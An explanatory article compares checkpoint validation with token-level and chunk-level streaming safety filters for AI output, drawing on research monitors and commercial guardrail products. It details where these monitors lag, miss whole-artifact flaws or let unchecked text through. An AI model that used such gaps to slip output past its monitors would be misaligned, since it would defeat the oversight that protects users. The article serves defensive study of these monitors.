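# Checkpoint validation and continuous filtering of AI-generated artifacts

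## What a safety filter checks, and when it can run

A safety filter is a program or model, separate from the generating model, that examines what a generative AI system produces and can block the output, alter it or flag it for a person. Companies put filters on chatbots, whose output somebody reads as it arrives, and on systems that produce *artifacts*, which are things people intend to keep or use, such as source files, documents or images. An artifact usually sits for a while before anybody uses it, so the operator can choose when to filter it. The filter can run on every token or small chunk during generation (*continuous filtering*), or it can run a fuller check only at chosen points, when somebody saves, commits, merges or publishes the artifact (*checkpoint validation*).

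What a safety filter checks for varies by product. A fair example is Bedrock Guardrails, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows*, a repost of an AWS article, lists its targets as attempts to trick the model into writing malicious code, topics the customer has banned (such as code that bypasses a login), harmful content, and sensitive information such as access keys, private keys and database connection strings. Since the update announced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025), the filter also checks for harmful content and personal data inside code. These checks do not test whether code is correct or generally secure. Software teams have older tools for that, which a checkpoint can run alongside the filter.

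### One function, from the first token to deployment

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant for a function that looks up an employee in the company's staff database, and the assistant produces this:

```python
def find_employee(name):
    db = connect(host="db.internal", user="app", password="tiger-42")
    return db.query("SELECT * FROM employees WHERE name = ?", [name])
```

The function works, and the question mark blocks a classic attack by preventing whatever the user types as the name from running as a database command. But the second line contains the database password in plain text, and the function never checks whether the person asking may see employee records. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses hosted by the American non-profit MITRE, lists the first flaw as *CWE-798* (hard-coded credentials) and the second as *CWE-862* (missing authorization).

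The assistant's language model produces the function one *token* at a time. A token is a short piece of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model picks each one based on the request and all the tokens before it. Most assistants *stream*, meaning that they display the tokens as the model produces them. Streaming makes an assistant feel more responsive, but it also makes real-time filtering harder, as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs in Amazon* (2024) notes, because part of the output is on the screen before the rest exists.

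A check could first run after a single token. It could next run after a chunk, such as a line of code, a sentence or a fixed number of characters, and then after the model finishes the response. It could also run later, when the developer or the assistant saves the function to a file.

From here on, the function goes through the same steps as any other code. Most teams keep their code in Git, a program that tracks changes to text files. A project's files and their revision history form a *repository*. A developer *commits* a change by recording it in that history on their own machine, along with who made it and when. They then *push* the commits to a remote repository, typically on a server, where colleagues can get them. Teams usually work on *branches*, which GitHub, a company that hosts repositories, defines as parallel versions of a repository that leave the main version untouched. A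 *pull request* proposes moving changes from one branch into another. GitHub's *About pull requests* gives one reason to use them, which is that reviewers can catch problems before they reach the main branch. If the reviewers accept the change, somebody *merges* it, and the team later *deploys* the merged code by installing it where real users run it.

That makes eight places for a check: token, chunk, finished response, save, commit, push, merge and deployment.

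### The checks that software teams already run

Several of these places had their own mechanisms for running checks long before coding assistants existed. A *hook* is a script that Git runs at a fixed moment. The pre-commit hook runs just before Git creates a commit, and if the script exits with an error code, Git abandons the commit. A pre-push hook can stop a push in the same way, and a pre-receive hook runs on the receiving server and can refuse the whole update. These three hooks are *gates*, checkpoints that an artifact must pass before it can move on. The post-receive hook isn't a gate, because it runs after the server has accepted the push. It can send an email about a problem but can't block the push. The pre-commit hook is only a soft gate, because the developer can skip it with the option `--no-verify`.

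In *continuous integration* (CI), developers often commit code to a shared repository, and a server builds and tests it each time. According to GitHub's *Continuous integration*, the tests can include linters, security checks and functional tests, and reviewers can read the results in the pull request before the merge. CI becomes a gate when the team protects the main branch so that GitHub blocks any merge until its required checks pass.

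Some of these tests run the code. Others use *static analysis*, which examines source code for faults without running it. A *linter* is a basic static analyser that mostly checks for style problems and simple mistakes. More thorough analysers trace values through the program to find out, for instance, whether text from an untrusted user can end up in a database command.

*Secret scanning* is a narrower search, for passwords, keys and other credentials. GitHub's *Secret scanning* describes a scanner that scans a repository's entire history on all branches, and scans it again when GitHub adds new types of secret. It raises an alert when it finds a secret, but by then the secret is already in the repository. GitHub's *About push protection* describes an earlier check that blocks the push itself and explains what the scanner found. If that scan times out, GitHub scans the commits after the push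 instead, so a slow scan can result in a later alert rather than a block.

### The check schedule

A *check schedule* is the list of points at which the filter runs. For an output of $T$ tokens, the part of the list that falls within generation is a series of token positions, which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, write as

$$\Gamma = (\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots, \gamma_K), \qquad 1 \le \gamma_1 < \gamma_2 < \dots < \gamma_K \le T.$$

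At position $\gamma_k$, the filter can read only the request and the output so far. The schedule can range from $\Gamma = (1, 2, \dots, T)$, a check after every token, to $\Gamma = (T)$, a single check when the response is complete. If `find_employee` is 60 tokens long, the first schedule calls the filter 60 times and the second calls it once. A filter that runs every 20 tokens has the schedule $(20, 40, 60)$.

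The list can continue past $T$. Saves, commits and merges have no token number, but they have an order, so a team might run $(20, 40, 60, \text{commit}, \text{merge})$, or drop the checks before the commit. A clean result at token 60 covers only the text the model produced. The developer may then edit the function before committing it, perhaps replacing the model's placeholder with a real password, and the later checks can catch such changes.

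### Detection latency and exposure

*Detection latency* is the time, or the amount of output, between the appearance of a flaw and its detection. Let $s$ be the token with which the flaw becomes complete. If the filter recognises the flaw at its first opportunity, and that opportunity falls within generation, the latency in tokens is

$$L = \min\{\gamma_k : \gamma_k \ge s\} - s.$$

Suppose the last character of the password arrives with token 30. A filter that checks every token has a latency of 0, one that checks every 20 tokens finds the password at token 40 and has a latency of 10, and one that waits for the finished response has a latency of 30. If the first check is at the commit, latency is better measured in time, and it depends on how long the developer takes to commit, which could be ten minutes or three days. If a check misses the password, the latency lasts until a later check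 catches it, if one does.

*Exposure* is what an undetected flaw can reach or do before detection, and latency alone doesn't determine it. A password left in a file on one laptop for an afternoon creates little exposure, while the same password in a public repository for five minutes is available to anyone who copied the repository in that time. Git keeps the old version even after the line is deleted, so GitHub tells users to revoke an exposed secret, not just remove it. Exposure is worse still if the password ships inside a program that customers install. MITRE points out that an attacker can read it out of the compiled program with a standard disassembler, and that the password stays in place until the maker patches the software.

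When the code moves from the laptop to the repository, it crosses a *trust boundary*, a point after which an artifact can affect people or systems that it could not affect before. Pushing and deploying both clearly cross one. Committing is less clear, because the commit stays on the developer's machine but puts the password into a history that the next push will include.

The two flaws in `find_employee` also become dangerous at different boundaries. The password is exposed as soon as the code is pushed, because everyone who can read the repository can read the password. The missing permission check does no harm until the function is deployed and running, when any user who can call it can read any employee's record.

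In chat, by contrast, a person uses the reply by reading it, so exposure begins with the first token displayed. A filter that runs only at token $T$ cannot prevent that exposure unless the operator withholds the text until then.

### False alarms and misses

A filter's *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags, and its *recall* is the share of harmful or flawed items that it catches. For example, if 50 of 1,000 generated functions contain a real password and the filter flags 45 of those 50, its recall is 90%. If it also flags 19 of the other 950, its false-positive rate is 2%. The developers then have 64 alerts to deal with, nearly a third of them false. The share of false alerts grows as real flaws become rarer. If only 5 of the 1,000 functions contained a password, the same two rates would produce about 20 false alerts and four or five genuine ones.

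Many filters compute a score and flag whatever scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually also raises the false-positive rate, so somebody has to decide which error is worse at the point where the filter runs. GitHub chose few false alarms for push protection, a gate that interrupts developers. According to GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023), the feature blocks only types of secret with low false-positive rates, so that developers know a block is worth investigating.

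Both rates also depend on what counts as one item. When Yu and colleagues measure false positives in streaming, they count a harmless response as wrongly flagged if the filter flags it at any point. Checking a 60-token function at every token therefore creates 60 chances for a false alarm, compared with one for a single check.

### Local flaws and whole-artifact flaws

The password is a *local flaw*, meaning that a few characters are enough to recognise it. A filter that has read `password="tiger-42"` can reasonably flag the code as suspect without reading the rest of the function or program. At `password=`, it is too early to flag anything, because the next tokens might be code that fetches the password from a protected store, which is roughly what MITRE recommends.

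The missing permission check is a *whole-artifact flaw*. No token in `find_employee` is wrong, and a reader can't be sure the check is missing until they reach the end. So a filter that checks at every one of the 60 tokens can't usefully detect this flaw any earlier than one that checks at token 60.

Even the end of the function may be too early to tell whether a permission check is missing. The check could be in the code that calls `find_employee` or in the web server's configuration, in which case the function is fine. The check could also exist but test the wrong thing. MITRE's entry gives the example of a message board that correctly verifies each user's password but then shows that user anybody's private messages, because it never checks whom a message is addressed to. A filter that searched for login code would find it and report no problem. Catching flaws like these requires looking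 at the whole repository, and sometimes also knowing who is supposed to see what. A check at merge can use more of this information than any check during generation.

The ratings in MITRE's catalogue fit this division. MITRE rates automated source code analysis highly for detecting hard-coded credentials, though it records some disagreement among experts about passwords that a program checks at its own login. For missing authorization, it calls automated static analysis "limited" and rates design reviews highly instead. Static analysis tools recognise common ways of writing a permission check but have difficulty with custom ones, and they may raise false alarms over functions that are intentionally public. The distinction is one of degree, and many flaws fall in between, such as a variable that takes untrusted text on line 5 and reaches a database command on line 40.

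An early check can therefore catch the password almost at once, but it requires many calls to the filter, each of which may raise a false alarm, and it can do almost nothing about the permission check. A late check can address both, but by then the code may already have done whatever it is able to do. AWS favors waiting, and the idea's current wording, "selective validation at strategic checkpoints", comes from an article that HKU SPACE AI Hub had reposted by July 2026. The question is when it is safe to wait for a boundary.

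## Filtering every token during generation

The schedule $\Gamma = (1, 2, \dots, T)$ involves no waiting for a boundary. Each time the generating model produces a token, the filter goes through the same short loop:

1. The filter takes the new token $y_t$ together with the request and all the earlier output.
2. It converts them into a *hidden state* $h_t$, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far.
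3. A small classifier converts $h_t$ into a harm score $c_t$ between 0 and 1.
4. A rule converts the scores so far into a decision.
5. Generation continues, or the system stops it and then shows a refusal, tries again or switches to another model.

The rule in step 4 makes a large difference. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and five tokens in a row score 0.1, 0.8, 0.3, 0.75 and 0.9. A rule that stops at the first flagged token stops at token 2, one that requires two flagged tokens in total stops at token 4, and one that requires two in a row stops at token 5. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares several options, including one that averages the scores in a moving window of 16 tokens and uses the highest average, so that one odd word matters less.

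Step 2 accounts for most of the computation. A filter designed for finished text rereads everything at each check, so for the 60-token `find_employee` it would process $1 + 2 + \dots + 60 = 1{,}830$ tokens instead of 60. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) explains that in a model that reads strictly from left to right, each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so earlier states stay valid when a new token arrives. A filter built on such a model therefore has to process only the new token. It must still give a verdict on every token, and Yu and colleagues point out that many of these verdicts concern text that stops mid-thought.

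### The Streaming Content Monitor

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) describe a filter of this kind, the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), in *From Judgment to Interference*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They trained it on FineHarm, their own dataset of about 29,000 prompts with responses. About 44% of the responses are harmful.

Training a token-level filter requires labels for individual tokens, and labelling them by hand is slow, so Li, Sheng and colleagues automated it. They had a language model split each response into sentences and label each sentence as harmful or harmless. They then dropped any response whose sentence labels contradicted the label for the whole response. In each harmful sentence, they marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the function words as harmless. For example, "find", "victim", "email" and "address" all count as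 harmful in an instruction to find the victim's email address. The labels therefore show which sentences are harmful, but they're a crude guide to which words are. The team also tried two methods that looked for specific harmful words, and both produced less accurate filters.

SCM itself is a language model from the Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, whose usual output layer the team replaced with two scorers. The *token scorer* gives every token a score $c_t$. The *holistic scorer* reads the hidden state of the last token and gives the whole response a score $c_{\text{hol}}$. The holistic scorer exists only during training, where it's supposed to teach the rest of the filter what harmful responses look like as a whole. Training minimizes

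$$L = \alpha L_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{hol}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}},$$

where the first two terms measure each scorer's errors and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The third term is the *consistency loss*. It encodes the rule that a harmful response must contain at least one harmful token:

$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log\left(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}} \cdot \max_t c_t\right).$$

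For example, if the holistic scorer gives a response 0.9 but the highest token score is 0.2, the loss is $-\ln 0.28 \approx 1.27$. If one token scores 0.9, the loss falls to $-\ln 0.91 \approx 0.09$. When $c_{\text{hol}}$ is close to 0, the loss is close to 0 whatever the token scores are. So this term pushes token scores up in harmful responses but does little to keep them down in harmless ones. The token labels have to do that.

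The results without the consistency loss mostly fit that reading. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing this loss lowered recall on harmful responses from 97.2% to 92.4% but raised *precision*, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful, from 97.1% to 99.0%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, however, removing it lowered both.

At run time, SCM stops the response once $k$ tokens in total, consecutive or not, have scored above the threshold. As the team raised $k$, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. For every 1,000 harmful responses, SCM at the lowest $k$ catches about 990 and wrongly stops about 190 harmless ones. At the highest $k$, it catches about 910 and wrongly stops about 19. The team suggests a low $k$ for filtering children's content and a higher one for customer service, and used $k = 4$ in its main results.

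These precision figures come from a dataset in which 44% of responses are harmful, and they would be lower where harmful responses are rarer.

SCM processed 18% of a harmful response's tokens on average before stopping it, and it caught more than 80% of harmful responses within the first 30% of their tokens. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 415 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. If the operator displays tokens immediately, a user may read a paragraph of harmful text even though the filter checks every token. The latency formula in the previous section assumed that the filter detects a flaw at its first opportunity, but a rule that waits for several flagged tokens deliberately delays detection.

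I would also be careful about applying the 18% figure to code.

Nearly all of FineHarm's harmful responses answer harmful prompts, which SCM also receives as input. About a third of the responses to harmful prompts are harmless, and many of those are presumably refusals. Much of the task may therefore be distinguishing refusals from agreements, which is often possible from the first sentence. By contrast, the request for `find_employee` is innocent, and a password could appear on any line.

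### Whole-response filters on unfinished text

An approach that needs fewer resources is to take a filter trained on finished responses and run it on each prefix as if it were complete. Li, Sheng and colleagues tested this by training ordinary Qwen2.5 classifiers on FineHarm's whole responses, then running them on both whole responses and prefixes. The table gives the *macro F1* for each, which is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

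| Model size | Trained and tested on whole responses | Same filter, run on prefixes | SCM, run on prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| 7 billion | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

All three whole-response filters performed worse on prefixes, mostly because of false alarms. The 7-billion-parameter filter correctly passed 93% of harmless responses when it saw them whole, but only 63% when it saw prefixes, even though the rule required ten tokens with scores of at least 0.9. Its detection of harmful responses rose from 92% to 98%, but only because it flagged so many responses overall. A classifier trained without partial sentences hasn't learned to treat them as unfinished.

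The 7-billion row shows the largest gap but is the least reliable. Its baseline scores lower on whole responses than the two smaller models do, although a larger model from the same family should normally do at least as well. Something probably went wrong in its training. SCM's lead of almost 19 points at that size, and its apparent win over whole-response filtering, are therefore partly due to a weak baseline. The 1.5-billion row is a better guide. There, switching to prefixes lowers the score by about 10 points, and training for prefixes recovers nearly all of them.

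### Probes inside the generating model

SCM is a second language model that runs alongside the first. A *probe* is instead a small classifier that reads the hidden states the generating model already computes to predict each next token. *PGuard* (2026), for instance, scores a token in the same pass that predicts the next one. *Stop Early, Spend Less* (Shu, Li and Xue, 2026) recommends probes mainly for their lower cost. According to the paper, a separate moderation model that runs after generation doubles the cost of inference and finds violations only once the response is complete.

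Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, built a probe with 20 million parameters and attached it to several open models, including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. The generating model itself doesn't change. For each token, Kelp compresses the model's hidden state and uses it to update a running memory $s$ of the evidence so far:

$$s'_t = (1 - z)\, s_{t-1} + z\, \hat{s}_t.$$

Here $\hat{s}_t$ is a candidate memory based on the new token, and $z$, which Kelp recomputes for each token, controls how much of the old memory the candidate replaces. Strong evidence of harm should produce a large $z$, and ambiguous words a small one. Kelp then moves the updated memory slightly further in the same direction to anticipate rising risk, and computes the harm score from the result.

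Li, Wu and colleagues trained Kelp on labels for whole responses, without labels for individual tokens. They assumed that harmful responses start out harmless and become harmful later, so their loss pushes the scores for the first ten tokens of every response towards "harmless" and the scores for the last ten towards the response's actual label. In between, it penalizes scores that jump around or fall.

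This training made a large difference when every token's verdict counted. On responses to prompts from WildGuard, a public safety dataset, a version with the memory but an ordinary loss reached an F1 of 0.84 when only the last token's verdict counted, but 0.51 when a single flagged token anywhere was enough to stop the response. With the special loss, the two figures were 0.85 and 0.83. The version with the ordinary loss judged finished responses well but partial ones poorly, much like the whole-response filters in the table.

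On three other test sets, Kelp's F1 under the one-token rule was 0.92, 0.80 and 0.80. Generating 1,024 tokens after a 1,000-token prompt took 22.68 seconds without Kelp and 23.10 seconds with it, an increase of 1.9%, or about 0.4 milliseconds per token.

Li, Wu and colleagues also trained Kelp on FineHarm to compare it with SCM. Under the one-token rule, the two had nearly equal macro F1 scores, 97.57 for Kelp and 97.45 for SCM. Kelp caught more of the harmful responses (99.1% against 97.2%) but also wrongly stopped more of the harmless ones (3.6% against 2.3%). The team also fine-tuned LlamaGuard3, a much larger filter with 8 billion parameters, on the same WildGuard data as Kelp. It reached an F1 of 0.89 to Kelp's 0.83, even though it ran only every ten tokens.

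Newer probes have somewhat higher reported scores. *ADTGuard* (2026) adds a 15.6-million-parameter module to Qwen3-8B and reports streaming F1 scores of 93.57 and 85.87 (out of 100) on test sets built from S-Eval (another safety dataset) and WildGuard.

The main limitation of probes is that they need access to the model's internals. A company that rents a model through an API usually gets only text back, so it can't use one. A probe is also specific to the model it was trained for. When Li, Wu and colleagues trained Kelp on another model's responses, it worked almost as well if the two models were closely related, but a probe for Qwen3-8B did noticeably worse when trained on a Llama model's responses. An operator who replaces the generating model should therefore expect to retrain the probe.

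### Forecasting the rest of the response

SCM and Kelp both try to anticipate harm to some extent, but StreamGuard, the filter introduced in *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), makes prediction its explicit task. It estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a response are. The paper gives the example of a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". A filter that looks for the first harmful passage may let this through, because nothing in it is usable yet.

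The training targets come from sampling. For a given prefix, Kavumba and colleagues had four language models write four continuations each. A safety classifier then scored each completed response between 0 and 1, and the average became the target:

$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{m=1}^{16} O\left(x,\, y_{\le t},\, \tilde{y}^{(m)}\right).$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\le t}$ the prefix, $\tilde{y}^{(m)}$ the $m$-th continuation and $O$ the classifier's score. If 12 of the 16 continuations score 1 and the rest score 0, the target is 0.75. A prefix such as "The" gets a low target even if the actual response was harmful, since most responses that begin with "The" are harmless. Generating the continuations takes a lot of compute, but it happens only during training. Once trained, StreamGuard reads the prefix and outputs a single score.

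The largest version has 8 billion parameters and stops after two flagged tokens in a row. It averaged an F1 of 81.9 across six test sets. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a filter of the same size that looks for the point where a response becomes unsafe, scored 80.4, and the Qwen3Guard version that reads whole responses scored 83.6. So forecasting closed about half of the gap between judging prefixes and judging the finished text.

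Kavumba and colleagues also measured how early StreamGuard stops unsafe responses, using 813 in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm begins. StreamGuard stopped 92.6% by the end of that sentence and 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. But the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of these responses, so the test provides little evidence about harm that appears late in a long output.

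Each decision took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds, depending on the filter. The slowest filter needed about 97% of the time an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes to produce a token, so it only just kept up. With a 70-billion-parameter model, which generates more slowly, it needed less than 10%. StreamGuard is slower than Kelp, which took 0.42 milliseconds, although the two teams used different set-ups. However, StreamGuard reads only text, so it works with any generating model.

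Forecasting also makes the trade-off between misses and false alarms explicit. When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the worst of the sampled continuations instead of the average, it stopped 95.1% of the unsafe responses on time, but its false-positive rate on harmless responses that resemble unsafe ones rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasting to cancel false alarms. In the paper's example, a token-level filter may block the phrase "how to overdose" at the last word even if the response is about preventing overdoses. FreoStream's fast filter scores each token as usual. When it flags one, a second copy of the filter with extra training writes a short prediction of how the response will continue, reasons about the whole response and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

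With GPT-4o as the generating model, FreoStream wrongly blocked 7.2% of sensitive but harmless exchanges, compared with 28.4% for the fast filter it builds on. The success rate of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick the model into harmful answers, fell from 17.2% to 12.5%. The second look reduced the wrongful blocking, but the drop in jailbreaks came from changes to how the team trained the fast filter. Without the second look, the jailbreak success rate was slightly lower, at 12.0%, because the second verdict sometimes overrules a correct alarm.

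Wang and colleagues report that FreoStream's total running time is comparable to the fast filter's because the second filter runs in parallel. FreoStream's lower false-alarm rate comes partly from waiting for the second filter, which may write up to 1,024 tokens before it produces a result. The generating model doesn't pause in the meantime, so the user can keep reading unless the operator holds the output back.

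Some probes forecast too. *AERIC* (2026) describes one that checks whether the generating model's hidden states are drifting towards an unsafe continuation, compared with safe responses to similar prompts. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) provides some evidence that hidden states contain this kind of information. It found that the states a model computes while reading its input already help predict, for instance, whether it will refuse or whether a jailbreak will succeed. The predictions were worse for longer outputs, and worse still for tasks that required knowledge from outside the model. The second limit would matter for the permission check in `find_employee`, since the model may not have seen the company's rules or the surrounding code.

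### Unfinished code

The filters above learned from examples of harmful text, and `find_employee` contains no harmful text. Somebody could train the same designs on labelled code flaws, and such a filter might well learn to flag `password="t` at once. But stopping generation there leaves half a function, which won't run. Cutting off a harmful chat reply protects the reader, but a developer still needs the function, so the assistant would have to go back and rewrite the line.

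Existing code checkers can't easily be used to filter each token, because most of them expect a complete file. A Python analyser would report a syntax error after `db = connect(host="db.internal",` because the bracket is still open, and it would do the same at many other points in a correct function. A useful check has to determine whether the unfinished code can still become a valid program.

*Constrained decoding* asks this question before each token. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) defines a programming language $L$ as the set of all strings that count as valid programs under some set of rules. If $u$ is the code so far, the decoder should allow a token $t$ only if some continuation $v$ would complete a valid program:

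$$t \text{ is allowed} \iff \text{there is a } v \text{ such that } utv \in L.$$

The decoder sets the probability of tokens that the constraint doesn't allow to zero, and the model picks from the rest. Because the constraint keeps these tokens from being generated, the errors it covers have no detection latency, whereas a filter like SCM reacts only after a token exists.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) applies this to *types*, the categories, such as number or text, that a programming language uses to reject operations that make no sense. Suppose a program in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, needs a number, and the model has written `name.`, where `name` is text. The decoder can allow `length`, which is a number. It must also allow `toUpperCase()`, which produces text, because the model could then add `.length`. It can rule out the misspelling `lenght`,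 since text has no such property. The method makes these decisions on partial words by using *prefix automata*, which track the continuations that are still possible as the code grows.

The method more than halved compilation errors across a range of models when they were writing new code, translating code or repairing it. The programs also worked correctly more often. Some compilation errors remained, so the finished program still needs to be checked with the compiler.

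More importantly, a program can satisfy every type rule and still be unsafe. `"tiger-42"` is valid wherever text is allowed. The missing permission check breaks no type rule either, because a function that returns employee records has the same type whether or not it first checks who is asking.

A security rule could in principle also work as a constraint. The decoder might forbid a quotation mark directly after `password=`, so that the model has to write a variable or a call that fetches the password from a protected store. The decoder would have to check the characters within each token, because the equals sign and the quotation mark may form a single token. The model could also easily get around the rule by accident, by writing `p = "tiger-42"` on one line and `password=p` on the next. To catch that, the decoder would have to track where each value comes from.

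The missing permission check is harder to catch because it's an omission. At almost every point in `find_employee`, the model could still add the check, so there are no grounds for the constraint to reject a token. The constraint could first act when the model starts to write code that would run the query or end the function without the check. It could then require a call to, say, `require_permission()`, but it couldn't verify that the call tests the right permission.

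## Checking in chunks and sentences, with a buffer

A filter can collect the output into chunks and check each chunk once, which is a middle option between checking every token and checking only the finished response. The operator chooses how large the chunks are and whether the user receives each chunk before or after its check. These two settings have different effects, so they are not a single choice between speed and safety.

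A filter that checks `find_employee` every 20 tokens finds the password at token 40, whether or not the operator holds text back. If the operator holds each chunk back until it passes, the developer receives only tokens 1 to 20. If the operator sends text immediately, the developer receives all 40 tokens, including the password, plus whatever the model writes while the check is running.

### Holding a chunk back or sending it first

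Amazon Bedrock Guardrails offers both arrangements for streamed responses. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default is *synchronous mode*, in which the service buffers one or more chunks and applies the customer's policies before sending the text. This delays every chunk by at least the length of the scan. In *asynchronous mode*, the service sends each chunk as soon as it is available and scans it in the background. This adds no delay, but the user may see inappropriate text before the scan finishes and Guardrails blocks the chunks that follow.

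Asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information. Masking replaces something like a phone number with a placeholder, and a service can't do that to text it has already sent. It therefore couldn't deliver `find_employee` with just the password blanked out, which would be the mildest fix. AWS says synchronous mode is more accurate because it scans every chunk before the user gets it. But the same filter would presumably give the same results on the same chunks in both modes, so the difference is whether users can receive text before it is checked.

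OpenAI's Guardrails library, a separate product, has a similar switch, but by default it checks a much larger chunk, the entire response. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* says that, by default, the user sees nothing until every check has finished. With `stream=True`, the text goes out at once while the output checks run, so a violation may appear briefly before a check catches it. (OpenAI has since moved the library's documentation, so newer versions may behave differently.) The gateway company Portkey also checks the complete response, but when the response is streamed, the user has already received the text, so the result is for information only.

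Products differ in how much text a user might read before an asynchronous filter reacts. Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violating text, the length of a long paragraph. The filter also reports the character position it has checked up to, so an application can tell which text on the screen is still unchecked.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open toolkit, exposes the two choices as separate settings. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* lists these defaults for streaming with output checks, which the operator has to turn on:

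- `chunk_size: 200`, the number of tokens that the toolkit collects before it runs the checks.
- `context_size: 50`, the number of tokens from the previous chunk that the filter reads again.
- `stream_first: True`, which sends each chunk to the user before checking it.

So the second check covers tokens 151 to 400, though only tokens 201 to 400 are new to the user. If a check fails, the stream ends with an error message, and the user keeps what has already arrived. Setting `stream_first` to `False` runs each check before sending the chunk, so the user never receives a chunk that fails.

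NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a small timing test of these defaults, with 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first token arrived after 0.55 seconds on average with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. But the 0.55 seconds don't include an output check, because the defaults send text before checking it. With the same chunk size and `stream_first: False`, a model that writes 40 tokens a second would need five seconds just to fill the first 200-token chunk. A reply shorter than that would appear all at once.

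Larger chunks give the filter more context, but they make the user wait longer if the operator holds text back for checking, and let more unchecked text through if the operator sends it first. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting invented facts, and warns that chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay but may miss violations that span two chunks.

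Other products use much smaller steps. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default of 50 characters for Bedrock agents, which is often less than one line of code. A Cisco gateway combines the two approaches. In blocking mode, it holds back the first 1,024 bytes, and after releasing them it scans again whenever the text has grown by at least 500 characters. These scans only match patterns, presumably because having a language model judge each chunk would be too slow.

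### SentGuard's one-sentence delay

Small chunks that the operator holds back would give the user little delay and no unchecked text, provided that the filter can keep up and can judge short, unfinished passages. SentGuard, the filter that Yu and colleagues published in June 2026, is an attempt at this. It works as follows:

1. The generating model writes the first sentence into a hidden buffer.
2. While the model writes the second sentence, SentGuard reads the request and the first one.
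3. If SentGuard finds the text safe, the user sees the first sentence. The model is by then on its third, and SentGuard reads the first two together.
4. If SentGuard finds the text unsafe, the system blocks or revises it before the user sees the new sentence.

The user is always at least a sentence behind the model, but the model rarely has to wait. Suppose the response has $M$ chunks of $n$ tokens each, the model writes $v$ tokens a second and each check takes $D$ seconds. Then the response finishes later than it would without a filter by

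$$(M-1)\,\max\left(0,\; D - \frac{n}{v}\right) + D.$$

The first part of the delay is the time by which each check outlasts the writing of the next chunk. The second is the whole of the final check, because no chunk is being written during it. In StreamSafe, the dataset that Yu and colleagues built for SentGuard, the average test response has 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and a check takes 36 milliseconds on average. At 160 tokens a second, a chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds to write, so the checks fit inside the writing time and the total delay is 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, each check takes slightly longer than writing a chunk, and the total delay grows to a little over 100 milliseconds. Stopping the model during every check would add $16 \times 36 = 576$ milliseconds at any speed.

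A single check on the finished response also adds only 36 milliseconds, but the user sees nothing until the whole response is generated. At 40 tokens a second, that takes about 4 seconds, whereas SentGuard could release its first chunk after roughly 0.3 seconds.

Yu and colleagues simulated these delays by replaying stored responses and assuming that every chunk and every check takes the average time. Real chunks vary in length. At 40 tokens a second, a one-token chunk takes only 25 milliseconds to write, less than the check on the chunk before it, so a live system would have some short stalls that don't appear in the averages.

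SentGuard's "sentences" average only 10 tokens because its splitter ends a chunk at every comma, full stop, question mark and exclamation mark. The splitter has no special rules for decimal numbers, web addresses or code.

### Training on prefixes

SentGuard is a Qwen3 language model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to answer "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe" and to give brief reasons. Its training dataset, StreamSafe, has about 62,000 examples in eight categories of harm, most of them prefixes cut from about 9,000 full conversations. Yu and colleagues marked the first harmful sentence in each unsafe response. They labelled prefixes ending before that sentence as safe, and labelled the full response and up to three prefixes from that point on as unsafe. Each safe response contributes one early prefix and the complete text.

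On average across five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point during streaming. The false-positive rate ranged from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF. In both averages, an "uncertain" label counts as a flag. An operator who blocked only on "unsafe" labels would get fewer false alarms but would probably catch some harmful responses later.

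On WildGuardTest, SentGuard flagged 88.7% of unsafe responses within two sentences, while Qwen3Guard-Stream, which classifies every token, flagged 52.8% with a similar false-positive rate (4.0%). The lead is large, and Yu and colleagues didn't build the dataset. But two sentences are only about 20 tokens if WildGuardTest's chunks are as short as StreamSafe's, and few responses can do much harm in 20 tokens. Like the Streaming Content Monitor, SentGuard also processes the request, so it may often only be detecting that the model has agreed to a harmful request. The metric also gives full credit for flagging an unsafe response before the harm appears. The filter is no less useful in chat for these reasons, but the 90.5% is weak evidence of how well it would work on code.

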